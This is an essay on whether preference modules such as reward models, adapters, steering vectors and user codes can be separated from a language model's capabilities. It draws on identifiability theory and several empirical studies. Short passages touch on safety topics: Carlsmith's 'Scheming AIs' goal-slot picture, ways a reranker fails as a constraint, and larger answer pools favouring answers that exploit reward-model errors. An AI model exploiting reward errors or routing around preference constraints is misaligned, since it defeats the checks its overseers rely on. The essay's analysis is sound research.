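# Whether learned preference modules can truly be separated from model capabilities

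## What is a preference module, and what would separating it from capabilities mean?

A preference module is any learned part of an AI system dedicated to representing preferences, such as which of two answers is better or what tone a particular user likes. Developers attach it to a generator, the underlying model that assigns probabilities to outputs and supplies the system's knowledge and skill. Capabilities are what the system can do or correctly answer when someone prompts or trains it to try. If preferences and capabilities were in separate parts, people could inspect, replace or restrict the preferences without changing the capabilities. Developers often assume this separation. For instance, *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents its plug-in reward model as leaving the generator's original capabilities intact.

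Whether that is true is partly a mathematical question about when a system's behavior is enough to recover its hidden parts, and partly an experimental question about what happens to trained language models when their preferences are changed.

### A language model with a reranker

In the simplest case, a language model writes several answers and a second model ranks them. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this setup with 113 reward models, each of which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. One generator, an open model called Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets covering mathematics, coding, factual questions and instruction-following. Each reward model scored all 16, and the researchers counted the answer it scored highest as the system's reply.

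The method is usually called best-of-N sampling. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that it needs no extra training and works with almost any generator. The generator's weights never change and the reward model generates no text, so this method should separate preferences from capabilities if any method can.

### Other forms of module

A reward model of this kind acts on finished answers, whereas a token-level value function scores an unfinished answer by the reward its possible completions would earn. For each candidate next token (a word or piece of a word), the system adds that score, with some weight, to the generator's log-probability, which shifts the generator's probabilities towards higher reward. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general method. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026)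 adds a gate that calls on the value function only at the few tokens likely to determine how the answer turns out.

A pair of small models can do a similar job without an explicit score. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) pairs a tuned small model with an untuned one. The system subtracts the untuned model's raw next-token scores from the tuned model's and adds the difference to the scores of a much larger generator. The models must share a vocabulary, though *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by working in bytes.

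Other modules attach inside the network. An adapter is a small set of added weights, trained while the generator's own weights stay fixed. Its output feeds into the generator's internal computation. *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* (2025) trains one adapter each for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty on top of Llama 2 7B, and keeps them separate from the generator's weights so that users can blend, reweight or negate them. A steering vector is a simpler module, a direction added to the network's activations as it runs. *Model vs. User* (2026) computes one by averaging the activations on examples of one value, subtracting the average for an opposing value, and multiplying the result by a chosen strength.

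Finally, there is the latent user code, a short list of numbers inferred from one person's past choices. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced it for reward models. The reward model takes the code as an extra input, so it can score the same answer differently for different people.

### How preference training works

Preference training usually starts from comparisons. A person, or another model, looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks one. To fit a reward model *r* to such choices, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring answer *y₁* to answer *y₂* depends on the gap between their rewards:

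$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\right)}$$

Training adjusts *r* until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the generator. The generator writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original generator. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator without a reward model. For each prompt, it raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the generator.

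Both methods produce a single tuned model with no separate module to detach. Anyone who also has the generator can compute an implicit reward by dividing the tuned model's probability for an answer by the generator's, taking the logarithm, and scaling the result. This reward behaves like a reward model's score, even though nobody trained a reward model to produce it.

### Audit, swap and constraint

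"Separable" could mean many things, and three tests pin it down.

For an audit, a preference module is separate if inspecting it tells us the preferences of the whole system. The reranker meets this test only in part. Its reward model chooses among 16 answers, but the generator produces those answers. If all 16 flatter the user, the reply will too, however low the reward model scores flattery.

In a swap, replacing the module changes the system's preferences and nothing else. Malik and colleagues' experiment is a swap repeated 113 times. The generator and the pool of answers stayed the same throughout, but the system's test results changed. Reward models that did better on RewardBench 2 also picked better answers, with a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the average result on the seven test sets. So a new reward model changes how many mathematics problems the system gets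 right. This seems unavoidable, since preferring correct answers to incorrect ones requires telling them apart.

Swapping the reward model is riskier when it is used in training. Malik and colleagues also ran RLHF on the same generator with 17 reward models. Most of the decent ones gave similar results, but performance dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different lineage than the generator, even if it ranked near the top of the benchmark.

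A preference module is a constraint only if limiting it also limits the system. Even if the reward model gives its lowest possible score to any instructions for building a weapon, the reranker will still return such instructions when all 16 answers contain them. Anyone with the generator's weights can also run it without the reward model. Generating more answers does not reliably fix the reranker's problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that a larger pool is also more likely to contain an answer that exploits the reward model's mistakes.

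### Separate files, separate functions, separate causes

A reward model and a generator are separate files, so an engineer can delete one and keep the other. People who call a system modular often mean more than this. They may mean that the parts have separate functions, with one handling only preferences and the other only knowledge. Or they may mean that the preferences and capabilities have separate causes, so that what shaped one had nothing to do with what shaped the other. Engineers choose the file boundary, but whether the functions and causes are also separate depends on training, which puts information wherever it reduces the error.

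Preferences and capabilities overlap in function, because a reward model that is supposed to supply preferences also needs skills of its own, such as mathematical ability to judge mathematical answers. In Malik and colleagues' tests, reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model with a strong record in mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than reward models ten times the size built on Llama 3.1 70B.

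The opposite failure is a module that is stored separately but has no effect. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that a reward model can learn to ignore its latent user code. The model can fit most of the choices from the prompt and answer alone, so it gives an answer the same score for every user. They tested this by inverting every choice a user had made, which should change the code drastically. On a simple dataset about favourite pets, the code flipped its sign when the system used Llama 3.2 3B but hardly moved with the larger Llama 3.1 8B. The code in the larger model could still be inspected or replaced, but replacing it would have made no difference.

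A module described as independent may still depend on the model it is attached to. In *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) attach what they call an independent value module to a frozen generator and describe its value space as isolated. Yet the module takes the generator's own hidden states as input, and the team trained a new module for each of four generators. It works well as a safety measure, cutting successful attacks on a set of harmful requests by 72 to 80 per cent. The evidence that capabilities survived is weaker, because it consists only of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and could miss a loss of ability in algebra, for example. Perplexity rose from 6.71 to 7.34 on Llama 3.2 3B and barely changed on the other three generators.

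Functions can also be separate inside a single file. The standard check is a double dissociation, in which disabling one part harms task A but not task B, and disabling another part harms B but not A. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) applies this check to small networks that reported either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. No grouping of individual neurons or rotation of the activations passed. A more general linear change of coordinates did produce two parts that passed, so whether a network looks modular depends on the coordinates used to describe its activations.

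Causes are the hardest to separate, because a reward model normally starts as a copy of a language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied what it keeps from that language model in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama, by the same developer with the same preference data, favoured "Freedom". The pattern held across ten leading reward models. On 27 positive prompts like this one, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. On 27 negative prompts, such as a request for the worst thing ever, the order reversed, as it should if the models really differ in what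 they favour.

The team then trained its own pairs with identical data and settings. In a run on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of the run, and then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring Llama and Gemma close together, and that many did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen. These measurements are mostly on single words, along a couple of dimensions of value, but they show that the text used to train the base model, as well as human choices, affected what ended up in the module.

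### What "identifiable" means

The three tests assume that there is a fact about which part of a model holds its preferences and which holds its capabilities, and that evidence could settle it. Statisticians call something identifiable if the available observations determine it uniquely, up to a stated and harmless set of transformations.

If two unknown numbers add up to 10, they might be 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or −90 and 100, and the sum alone can't tell us which. All the pairs that add up to 10 form an equivalence class, the set of different internal descriptions that fit the same observations equally well. More information shrinks the class. If we also know that the product is 21, the numbers must be 3 and 7, but we still don't know which came first. The pair is then identifiable up to order, and the order usually doesn't matter.

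Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a strict definition of identifiability: a model is identifiable if two different parameter settings never produce the same distribution of observations. In their counterexample, a computer simulates a coin flip by drawing a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a deviation of 2 gives the same coin as a mean of 10 with a deviation of 20. The problem is in the model, so neither more flips nor a better estimation method can tell the two settings apart.

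Reward models have a mild form of this ambiguity. Only the difference between two rewards enters the Bradley–Terry formula, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. This is harmless if the aim is to rank answers, but other ambiguities might not be. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) points out that recovering something up to an equivalence class is useful only when the class is narrow enough to support conclusions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data.

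Splitting a finished system into a generator and preferences poses the same problem as recovering two numbers from their sum. Under the token-level recipe, the score of each next token is a generator term plus a preference term. The total alone doesn't determine the two terms, because any amount can be moved from one to the other without changing it. An observer who also has the generator can subtract its term from the total to get the preference term.

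### Is there a goal slot?

The modules discussed so far are components that engineers added. The same question arises within a single trained network, where nobody designed a separate preference module and people disagree about whether one exists.

In the report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith describes the picture behind much of the writing on AI risk, in which an AI has a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-pursuing engine". The engine consists of a model of the world, an ability to reason about means and ends, and whatever other skills the system has. Training could change the goal without changing the engine, which would then pursue the new goal as well as it pursued the old one. The main argument for this picture is based on generality. People often do a decent job on their first attempt at an unfamiliar task, so they must have some reasoning ability that they can apply to almost any goal.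 An AI that handles many kinds of tasks probably needs the same.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can pursue many different goals, an algorithm can offer it either-or choices between goals and use its behaviour to reconstruct an approximate model of its environment. The reconstruction gets more accurate as the agent becomes more competent or can manage longer sequences of goals. This is good evidence that such agents have a world model they can use for many goals. It is weaker evidence that an agent's goals are separate from that model, because the theorem assumes agents that receive their goal as an input.

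On the rival view, end-to-end training blurs the boundaries between an AI's parts until no separate values object exists. Wanting a fair trial, for example, requires concepts of courts, evidence and guilt, which belong to a model of the world, so a full statement of a person's values would include much of the world model. A planner could not work from a finished list of how good every possible future is, because the list would be impossibly long, so it would have to keep consulting the model of what people want. Training then fits the parts to one another. The world model comes to encode preferences in how it categorizes things, and the planner picks up habits that suit the goals it was trained to pursue. If this is right, the closest thing to a values object is the whole AI.

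Carlsmith leaves open how separable values are from capabilities, treating separability as a spectrum with humans somewhere in the middle. In his example, Bob and Fred have equal intelligence and stamina and apply for the same job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will slow him down however hard he tries. If AI systems resemble Bob, replacing their values would also change their competence.

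Direct searches for a goal inside a network have so far been small. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports training up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then training a classifier to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifier failed, which the paper attributes to many different weight settings serving the same goal. But a better method might succeed, and networks this simple do no planning in which a goal could play a part. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an attempt to find and redirect a small agent's goal. It found reflexes tied to particular goals, some of them partly redirectable, but no general reasoning that could be aimed at a new goal, though an agent in a toy world may never have needed such reasoning.

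## Can separate factors be recovered from data alone?

Finding goals inside a trained network is hard partly because nobody knows what the right answer would look like. Statisticians have long studied a simpler version of this problem, in which they assume the hidden parts exist and ask only whether data can reveal them.

In a latent-variable model, hidden factors **z** = (z₁, …, z_d) produce the observations **x**. For a photograph, the factors might be the object, its position and the lighting, and **x** is the grid of pixels. For a language model's answers, two of the factors might be knowledge and preference, and **x** is the text. The model consists of a distribution *p*(**z**) over the factors and a rule *p*(**x**|**z**) for turning factors into observations. Anyone who collects data sees only **x**, whose distribution averages over all the factor values that could have produced it:

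$$p(\mathbf{x}) = \int p(\mathbf{x}\mid\mathbf{z})\,p(\mathbf{z})\,d\mathbf{z}$$

Training adjusts the model until its *p*(**x**) matches the data. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that training generally guarantees nothing more than this match. The learned *p*(**z**) and *p*(**x**|**z**) can both be wrong and still give the correct *p*(**x**) if their errors cancel.

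Researchers call a learned representation disentangled if each true factor affects only one of its coordinates. A coordinate is entangled if changing it alone changes several true factors. An entangled "preference" coordinate would fail the swap test, because replacing its value would also change the system's knowledge.

### A preference dial that also changes knowledge

Let *k* stand for how much a system knows and *u* for how strongly it prefers, say, gentle answers to blunt ones. Suppose that the two are independent and that each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define a new pair:

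$$k' = \frac{k+u}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u' = \frac{k-u}{\sqrt{2}}$$

On a plot of *k* against *u*, this turns the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them. The cloud of points is round, so it looks the same on the new axes. Each new variable has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means they are independent. The pair (*k′*, *u′*) therefore has the same distribution as (*k*, *u*).

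Suppose one generator turns (*k*, *u*) into text. Another takes (*k′*, *u′*), undoes the rotation in its first layer, and then runs the same computation. Both give every possible text the same probability, so no amount of text could distinguish them.

A developer who ended up with the rotated generator might label *u′* "preference" and expect to adjust it without changing knowledge. But moving *u′* from 0 to 1 while holding *k′* at 0 moves *k* from 0 to 0.71 and *u* from 0 to −0.71, so it changes knowledge as much as preference.

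The rotated generator still contains all the information, but in unhelpful coordinates. To lower *u* by 1 and leave *k* unchanged, the developer would have to lower *k′* by 0.71 and raise *u′* by 0.71. The developer could not work out these adjustments from the text.

### When the mixing is linear

This ambiguity is an old problem in factor analysis, a statistical method that models observations as weighted sums of hidden Gaussian factors plus noise. Hyvärinen and colleagues attribute it to a shortage of equations. Means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution, and *n* observed variables have only about *n*²/2 distinct covariances, too few to solve for *n*² unknown weights.

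Independent component analysis (ICA) avoids this problem by assuming that the factors are not Gaussian. If *k* and *u* are instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, their plot is a square, which looks like a diamond from axes turned by 45 degrees. At the corner where *k′* is largest, *u′* must be 0, so *k′* and *u′* are not independent. Anyone who knows that the true factors are independent can therefore rule out the rotated pair.

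Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short general proof. Standard preprocessing reduces the unknown mixing to an orthogonal matrix **A**, which is a rotation, possibly with a flip. If the rotated factors are still independent, their joint log-density is a sum of one-variable terms, so all its mixed second derivatives are zero. This requires **A**ᵀ**DA** to be diagonal, where **D** is the diagonal matrix of second derivatives of the original factors' log-densities. If the entries of **D** all differ, **A** can only reorder the factors or flip their signs. For standard Gaussian factors, the entries are all the same constant, so every rotation satisfies the requirement.

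A single Gaussian factor does not prevent recovery, since its constant can still differ from the other entries. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) states the classical condition that the factors must be independent and at most one can be Gaussian. The order, scale and sign of the factors remain unknown, which is usually harmless.

### When the mixing is nonlinear

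Neural networks do much more than add up weighted factors, and once the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function, the guarantee disappears. The mathematician Georges Darmois had found the reason by 1952. Given any two observed variables *x₁* and *x₂*, he defined a new one:

$$g(\xi_1,\xi_2) = P(x_2 < \xi_2 \mid x_1 = \xi_1)$$

Suppose *x₁* is the length of an answer and *x₂* is its politeness score. Darmois's formula replaces each politeness score with its percentile among answers of the same length. At every length the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they carry no information about length. Length and the politeness percentile then look like two independent hidden factors. But an analyst could just as well start with politeness and adjust length, or start with some mixture of the two, and get a different pair each time.

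*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the result absurd because, if independence is the only criterion, any observed variable could count as a hidden factor. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that the construction produces independent components even when the true factors were not independent. Non-Gaussian factors no longer help either, because a nonlinear function can give each component any distribution the analyst expects.

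In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised the construction and showed that nonlinear ICA has infinitely many solutions unless something restricts the mixing function. Their result left open how badly a wrong solution could mix the true factors.

### The Locatello theorem

The answer is that it can mix all of them. In machine learning the standard reference is Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Their Theorem 1 takes any number of factors *d* > 1 and any distribution *P* whose density is a product of one-factor densities, *p*(**z**) = ∏ᵢ *p*(zᵢ), which means that the factors are independent. There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* from the support of **z** (the set of values it can take) onto itself that satisfy both of these conditions:

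$$\frac{\partial f_i(\mathbf{w})}{\partial w_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

$$P(\mathbf{z} \le \mathbf{w}) = P(f(\mathbf{z}) \le \mathbf{w}) \quad \text{for all } \mathbf{w} \text{ in the support}$$

The derivative condition means that every new factor depends on every old one, so the two sets are completely entangled. "Almost everywhere" allows exceptions only on a set of points whose total probability is zero. The new factors also have the same joint distribution as the old ones, by the probability condition.

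The proof builds such a function from the rotation in the knowledge and preference example.

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, written as a number between 0 and 1. The factors are still independent, and each is now uniform. Call this step *g*.
2. Stretch each uniform factor into a standard Gaussian, using the inverse of the Gaussian's cumulative distribution. Call this step *h*. The cloud of points is now round.
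3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix **A** that has no zero entries. The cloud looks the same as before, but each coordinate is now a mixture of all the old ones.
4. Undo the stretching and then the percentiles, which gives every coordinate its original distribution back.

In one line, with **w** as the input:

$$f(\mathbf{w}) = g^{-1}\big(h^{-1}(\mathbf{A}\,h(g(\mathbf{w})))\big)$$

Multiplication by **A** is the only step that mixes the coordinates, and because **A** has no zero entries, every new factor depends on every old one. Infinitely many matrices are suitable, and each gives a different *f*. Locatello and colleagues construct a family of them, **A** = **I** − 2**vv**ᵀ, by varying the unit vector **v**.

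The stretching step extends the theorem to distributions without rotational symmetry. Let *k* and *u* each be uniform between 0 and 1, so their plot is a square. Rotating the square directly would tilt it, and the tilt would be visible in the data. Stretching it into a round cloud, rotating the cloud and squeezing it back gives the same square, with the points inside rearranged. If a developer then holds *k′* at 0.50 and moves *u′* from 0.50 to 0.84, *k* goes from 0.50 to 0.76 and *u* from 0.50 to 0.24. Linear ICA still works on uniform factors because it doesn't allow the stretching.

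Any generative model with factors **z** has a counterpart with factors *f*(**z**) that undoes *f* before producing **x**. Both models give the same distribution of **x**, so a method that uses only **x** must return the same representation for both. That representation is entangled with respect to at least one of them, even with infinite data. The theorem requires the hidden factors to be continuous but puts no condition on **x**, so it applies to text as well as images.

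Allowing factors to be dependent does not make them recoverable from data alone. This matters because knowledge and preference are probably not independent in real systems, and Locatello and colleagues proved their theorem only for independent factors. Khemakhem and colleagues extend the non-identifiability result to factors with any distribution. They use Hyvärinen and Pajunen's result to transform dependent factors into independent Gaussian ones, rotate those, and transform back.

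### Training more than 12,000 models

A worst case might never come up in practice, so Locatello and colleagues also tested the methods people were using. All six were variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and then rebuild it. Each method added its own penalty meant to separate the factors across the numbers in the code. The researchers ran every method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per setting, on seven sets of simple images, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had the same network architecture and a code of ten numbers.

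The images showed small shapes, cars, toys and coloured objects, with known factors such as position and orientation. The researchers used these factors only after training, to score each model on six measures of how well it had separated them.

The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variation in the scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. On the car images, a model with a poor setting could outscore one with a good setting because of its random seed. The methods mostly made the coordinates of the sampled codes uncorrelated. But researchers normally use the average code for each image, and with most methods its coordinates generally became more correlated as the penalty increased.

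Some models did separate the factors well, but the researchers found no way to identify them without labels. Quantities computed without labels, such as the error in rebuilding the images, did not reliably track the separation scores. Borrowing good settings from a labelled data set hardly helped. In repeated trials, the researchers chose the best setting on one data set and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. On the same data set and measure, with a new seed, the chosen setting matched or beat the random model 80.7 per cent of the time. This fell to 59.3 per cent on a different data set, and to 54.9 per cent when the measure also changed, which is little better than chance.

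These were small networks trained on toy images, all from one family of methods. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) expanded the study to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* and reached the same conclusions.

### Seeds and steering vectors in language models

Researchers who look for separate factors inside language models run into a similar problem. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a long learned list. It learns the list without labels, and researchers then try to interpret each feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random seed. In autoencoders with about 131,000 features, only 30 per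 cent of the features were shared across seeds. A feature that someone labels "flattery" after one run might therefore not exist in the next.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is partly the rotation problem again. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, and checked how often each feature reappeared when they changed the random seed. The average was about 75 per cent, with most features returning nearly always and a smaller group almost never. The unstable features still occupied much the same region of activation space from run to run, but seemed to lie along different axes within it. The region is large, though, with an effective dimension around 60 per cent of the whole space, so recovering it doesn't narrow down the features very much.

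Removing the features that recurred damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. So the complete scrambling that the theorem allows does not happen here. Sparsity and the training process favour some solutions over others. But they could favour the same wrong solution every time, so a feature that always recurs may not be a true factor.

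Steering vectors are also ambiguous. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that some directions in a network's activations have almost no effect on its output, so adding one to a steering vector gives a different vector with the same behaviour. Their proof treats the network's response as linear, which is reasonable only for small changes to the activations. They also tested five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Adding random perpendicular directions made little difference, with average effects of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations.

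Venkatesh and Kurapath also extracted vectors for the same trait by two methods. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in substantially opposite directions (a cosine similarity of −0.54), yet their measured effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. They interpret this as evidence that many vectors have the same effect. It could also mean that neither vector had much effect, and comparing the two can't rule that out. There is stronger support for the theoretical point that a vector can make a model more polite without being the model's own representation of politeness.

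### How much carries over to preference training

The theorem assumes that the model can be any function, and restricting the function can restore identifiability. Linear mixing is one such restriction. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* proves that conformal maps, which preserve angles, are another. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) recovers the factors without labels by making assumptions only about how they mix. To apply such a result to a language model, we would have to show that the function that turns knowledge and preference into text meets its condition, which would be hard for a network with billions of weights.

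The theorem also assumes that the data has no labels, but preference training uses many. An observed label that shifts the hidden factors, known as an auxiliary variable, can make them identifiable, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) treats this as the key to the nonlinear problem. But preference training labels answers, not the factors behind them. A person might choose an answer because it is correct, because it is friendly, or for both reasons, so the choice mixes knowledge and preference.

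The theorem also does not apply directly when a developer freezes a generator and attaches a reward model, because the developer sets the boundary between them instead of inferring it from data. It is more relevant to systems that learn both parts together, and to latent user codes, whose numbers have no labeled meanings. One number in such a code could mix a user's tastes with the user's expertise.

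Locatello and colleagues say that separation may be possible in practice, because real data have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. But their theorem shows that a good fit does not prove separation. Perplexity, for instance, measures fit, and it would be identical for the two generators in the knowledge and preference example.

Unlike the researchers with the toy images, language model developers have large collections of questions with known answers, which serve as labels for knowledge. They can turn the supposed preference dial, ask the questions again, and count how many answers change from right to wrong. This test would catch *u′* in the example, but it would miss changes to any knowledge that the questions don't cover.

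## What extra information makes separation possible?

Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone cannot rule out a completely entangled representation. Several kinds of extra information can, including labels for the context each observation came from and pairs of observations that share some of their hidden factors. Both work only under certain conditions, which ordinary preference data rarely meets unless the people collecting it plan for them.

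### Contexts that shift the hidden factors

In the knowledge and preference example, nobody could tell the rotated pair from the true pair because the cloud of points was round. Suppose the texts come from two contexts. In the first, knowledge and preference both have variance 1, as before. In the second, knowledge has variance 4 and preference still has variance 1, which makes the cloud an ellipse. The two rotated variables then have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are not independent. Anyone who knows that the true factors are independent within each context can therefore reject the rotated pair.

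Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, proved a version of this for nonlinear mixing. The context label is their auxiliary variable, written *e* here. They assume that the *n* hidden factors are independent of one another within each context, so that their joint log-density is a sum with one term per factor:

$$\log p(\mathbf{z}\mid e) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(z_i, e)$$

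The factors can still be correlated in the pooled data, for instance if one context raises several of them at once. The mixing can be any smooth function with a smooth inverse. The demanding condition is that the contexts must change the factors' distributions in enough different ways, which takes at least 2*n* + 1 contexts. With infinite data, the method then recovers every factor, up to their order and an invertible rescaling of each one. It trains a network to tell real pairs of observation and context from pairs with shuffled contexts.

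Khemakhem and colleagues extended the result to noisy observations and built it into a variational autoencoder called iVAE. They assume that each factor's distribution belongs to an exponential family, so *k* statistics of the factor capture all of the context's influence. For a Gaussian factor whose mean and variance both shift, the two statistics are *z* and *z*². For *n* factors, the theorem requires *nk* + 1 distinct contexts, so two factors with two statistics each require five.

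The count comes from solving a set of linear equations. Leaving out noise, the log-probability of an observation in context *e* is

$$\log p(\mathbf{x}\mid e) = \mathbf{T}(\mathbf{z})\cdot\boldsymbol{\lambda}(e) + a(\mathbf{x}) + b(e)$$

where **T**(**z**) lists all *nk* statistics, **λ**(*e*) lists the weights that the context gives them, and the other two terms depend on the observation alone or the context alone. Now take a rival model, with factors **z̃**, that fits the data equally well. Its log-probabilities must match in every context. Subtracting the equation for a baseline context *e₀* from the equation for each other context removes *a*(**x**), which includes everything the unknown mixing function does to the density. What remains is

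$$\mathbf{T}(\mathbf{z})\cdot[\boldsymbol{\lambda}(e_j)-\boldsymbol{\lambda}(e_0)] = \tilde{\mathbf{T}}(\tilde{\mathbf{z}})\cdot[\tilde{\boldsymbol{\lambda}}(e_j)-\tilde{\boldsymbol{\lambda}}(e_0)] + \text{constant}_j$$

Solving for *nk* statistics takes *nk* such equations, which requires *nk* contexts plus the baseline. The weight differences must also be linearly independent, so a context doesn't count if its weight difference is a linear combination of the others.

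The solution has the form **T**(**z**) = **A** **T̃**(**z̃**) + **c**, so the true statistics could still be a linear mixture of the learned ones. If each factor has at least two statistics, mild smoothness conditions restrict **A** so that each learned factor matches a single true one. The factors' order and scales remain unknown. A recovered preference coordinate might be reversed or unevenly scaled, but changing it would not alter knowledge.

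Khemakhem and colleagues also identify a case where no number of contexts is enough to separate the factors. If the factors are Gaussian and the contexts change only their means, each context moves the cloud of data points without changing its shape. A round cloud stays round on rotated axes wherever it is centered, so the rotated pair is independent in every context.

In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, iVAE recovered two factors from five contexts, and an ordinary variational autoencoder did not. In a larger test with five factors and 40 contexts of 1,000 observations each, iVAE's mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was above 0.95. MCC is the average correlation between each learned coordinate and the true factor it is paired with. Three autoencoders without the context labels failed to recover the factors.

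Recognising the context is not enough to separate the factors. In another of these simulations, one observed variable shifted so strongly between contexts that it was enough to identify them. An older method, which learns by classifying contexts, classified them very accurately but never separated the factors. A model that recognises users by a verbal habit could fail in the same way.

These theorems assume unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* derives a required sample size that grows in proportion to the number of factors and shrinks as the contexts become more informative. Halving the error should take four times as much data. The paper's simulations support the first two relationships, but more data barely reduced the error. The error should have fallen as the sample size to the power −0.5, but the exponent in the best configuration was −0.0014.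 The paper attributes this to the training procedure, but anyone using the method still has to train a network.

### Which preference data could meet these conditions?

The obvious context is the user, with the answers each person chose as the observations. The theorem then requires that how knowledgeable and how warm an answer is be independent within one person's choices. Users must also differ in every factor. If knowledge has the same distribution for all users, its weights never change, and the equations have no unique solution. A group of people who differ only in taste would therefore not be enough.

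Instructions are easier to vary, because a developer can generate answers under hundreds of them, some asking for a blunt tone and others for answers at the level of a first-year student. Changing the environment, such as from a medical helpline to a joke forum, would also shift both knowledge and tone, but if the two always shift together, the weight differences are not independent.

Two Gaussian factors would need five contexts, and some existing data sets have fewer. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has two, one judged for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. UltraFeedback is a collection of prompts and answers that GPT-4 scored for qualities such as honesty and truthfulness, and Kim and Kim used a version with four types of simulated user. PRISM, which records feedback from many individual people, has far more contexts. But the factors must also be independent within each user's choices, and having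 many users doesn't ensure that. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.63 between truthfulness and instruction-following in UltraFeedback. For the theorem to apply to those two factors, differences between contexts would have to explain all of that correlation.

The iVAE proof also doesn't cover text, because it assumes continuous observations and text is made of discrete words. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that the result held for discrete observations too, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their simulations suggest that the factors can be recovered from discrete data, but they no longer have a theorem. An analyst could instead use a network's activations, which are continuous, but would then have to show that the activations preserve all the factors.

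### Pairs that share one part

Auxiliary-variable methods need every factor to change. A different approach uses what stays the same, and it doesn't need independent factors. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, study pairs of observations such as a photograph and an edited copy. They divide the hidden factors into content **c**, which is identical in both, and style **s**, which may differ:

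$$\mathbf{x} = f(\mathbf{c}, \mathbf{s}), \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{x}} = f(\mathbf{c}, \tilde{\mathbf{s}})$$

Their goal is block-identifiability, which means recovering a group of factors as a whole without separating the factors inside it. A learned code **ĉ** block-identifies the content if **ĉ** = *h*(**c**) for some invertible function *h*. The code then contains all the information about the content and nothing else, though each number in it may depend on several content factors.

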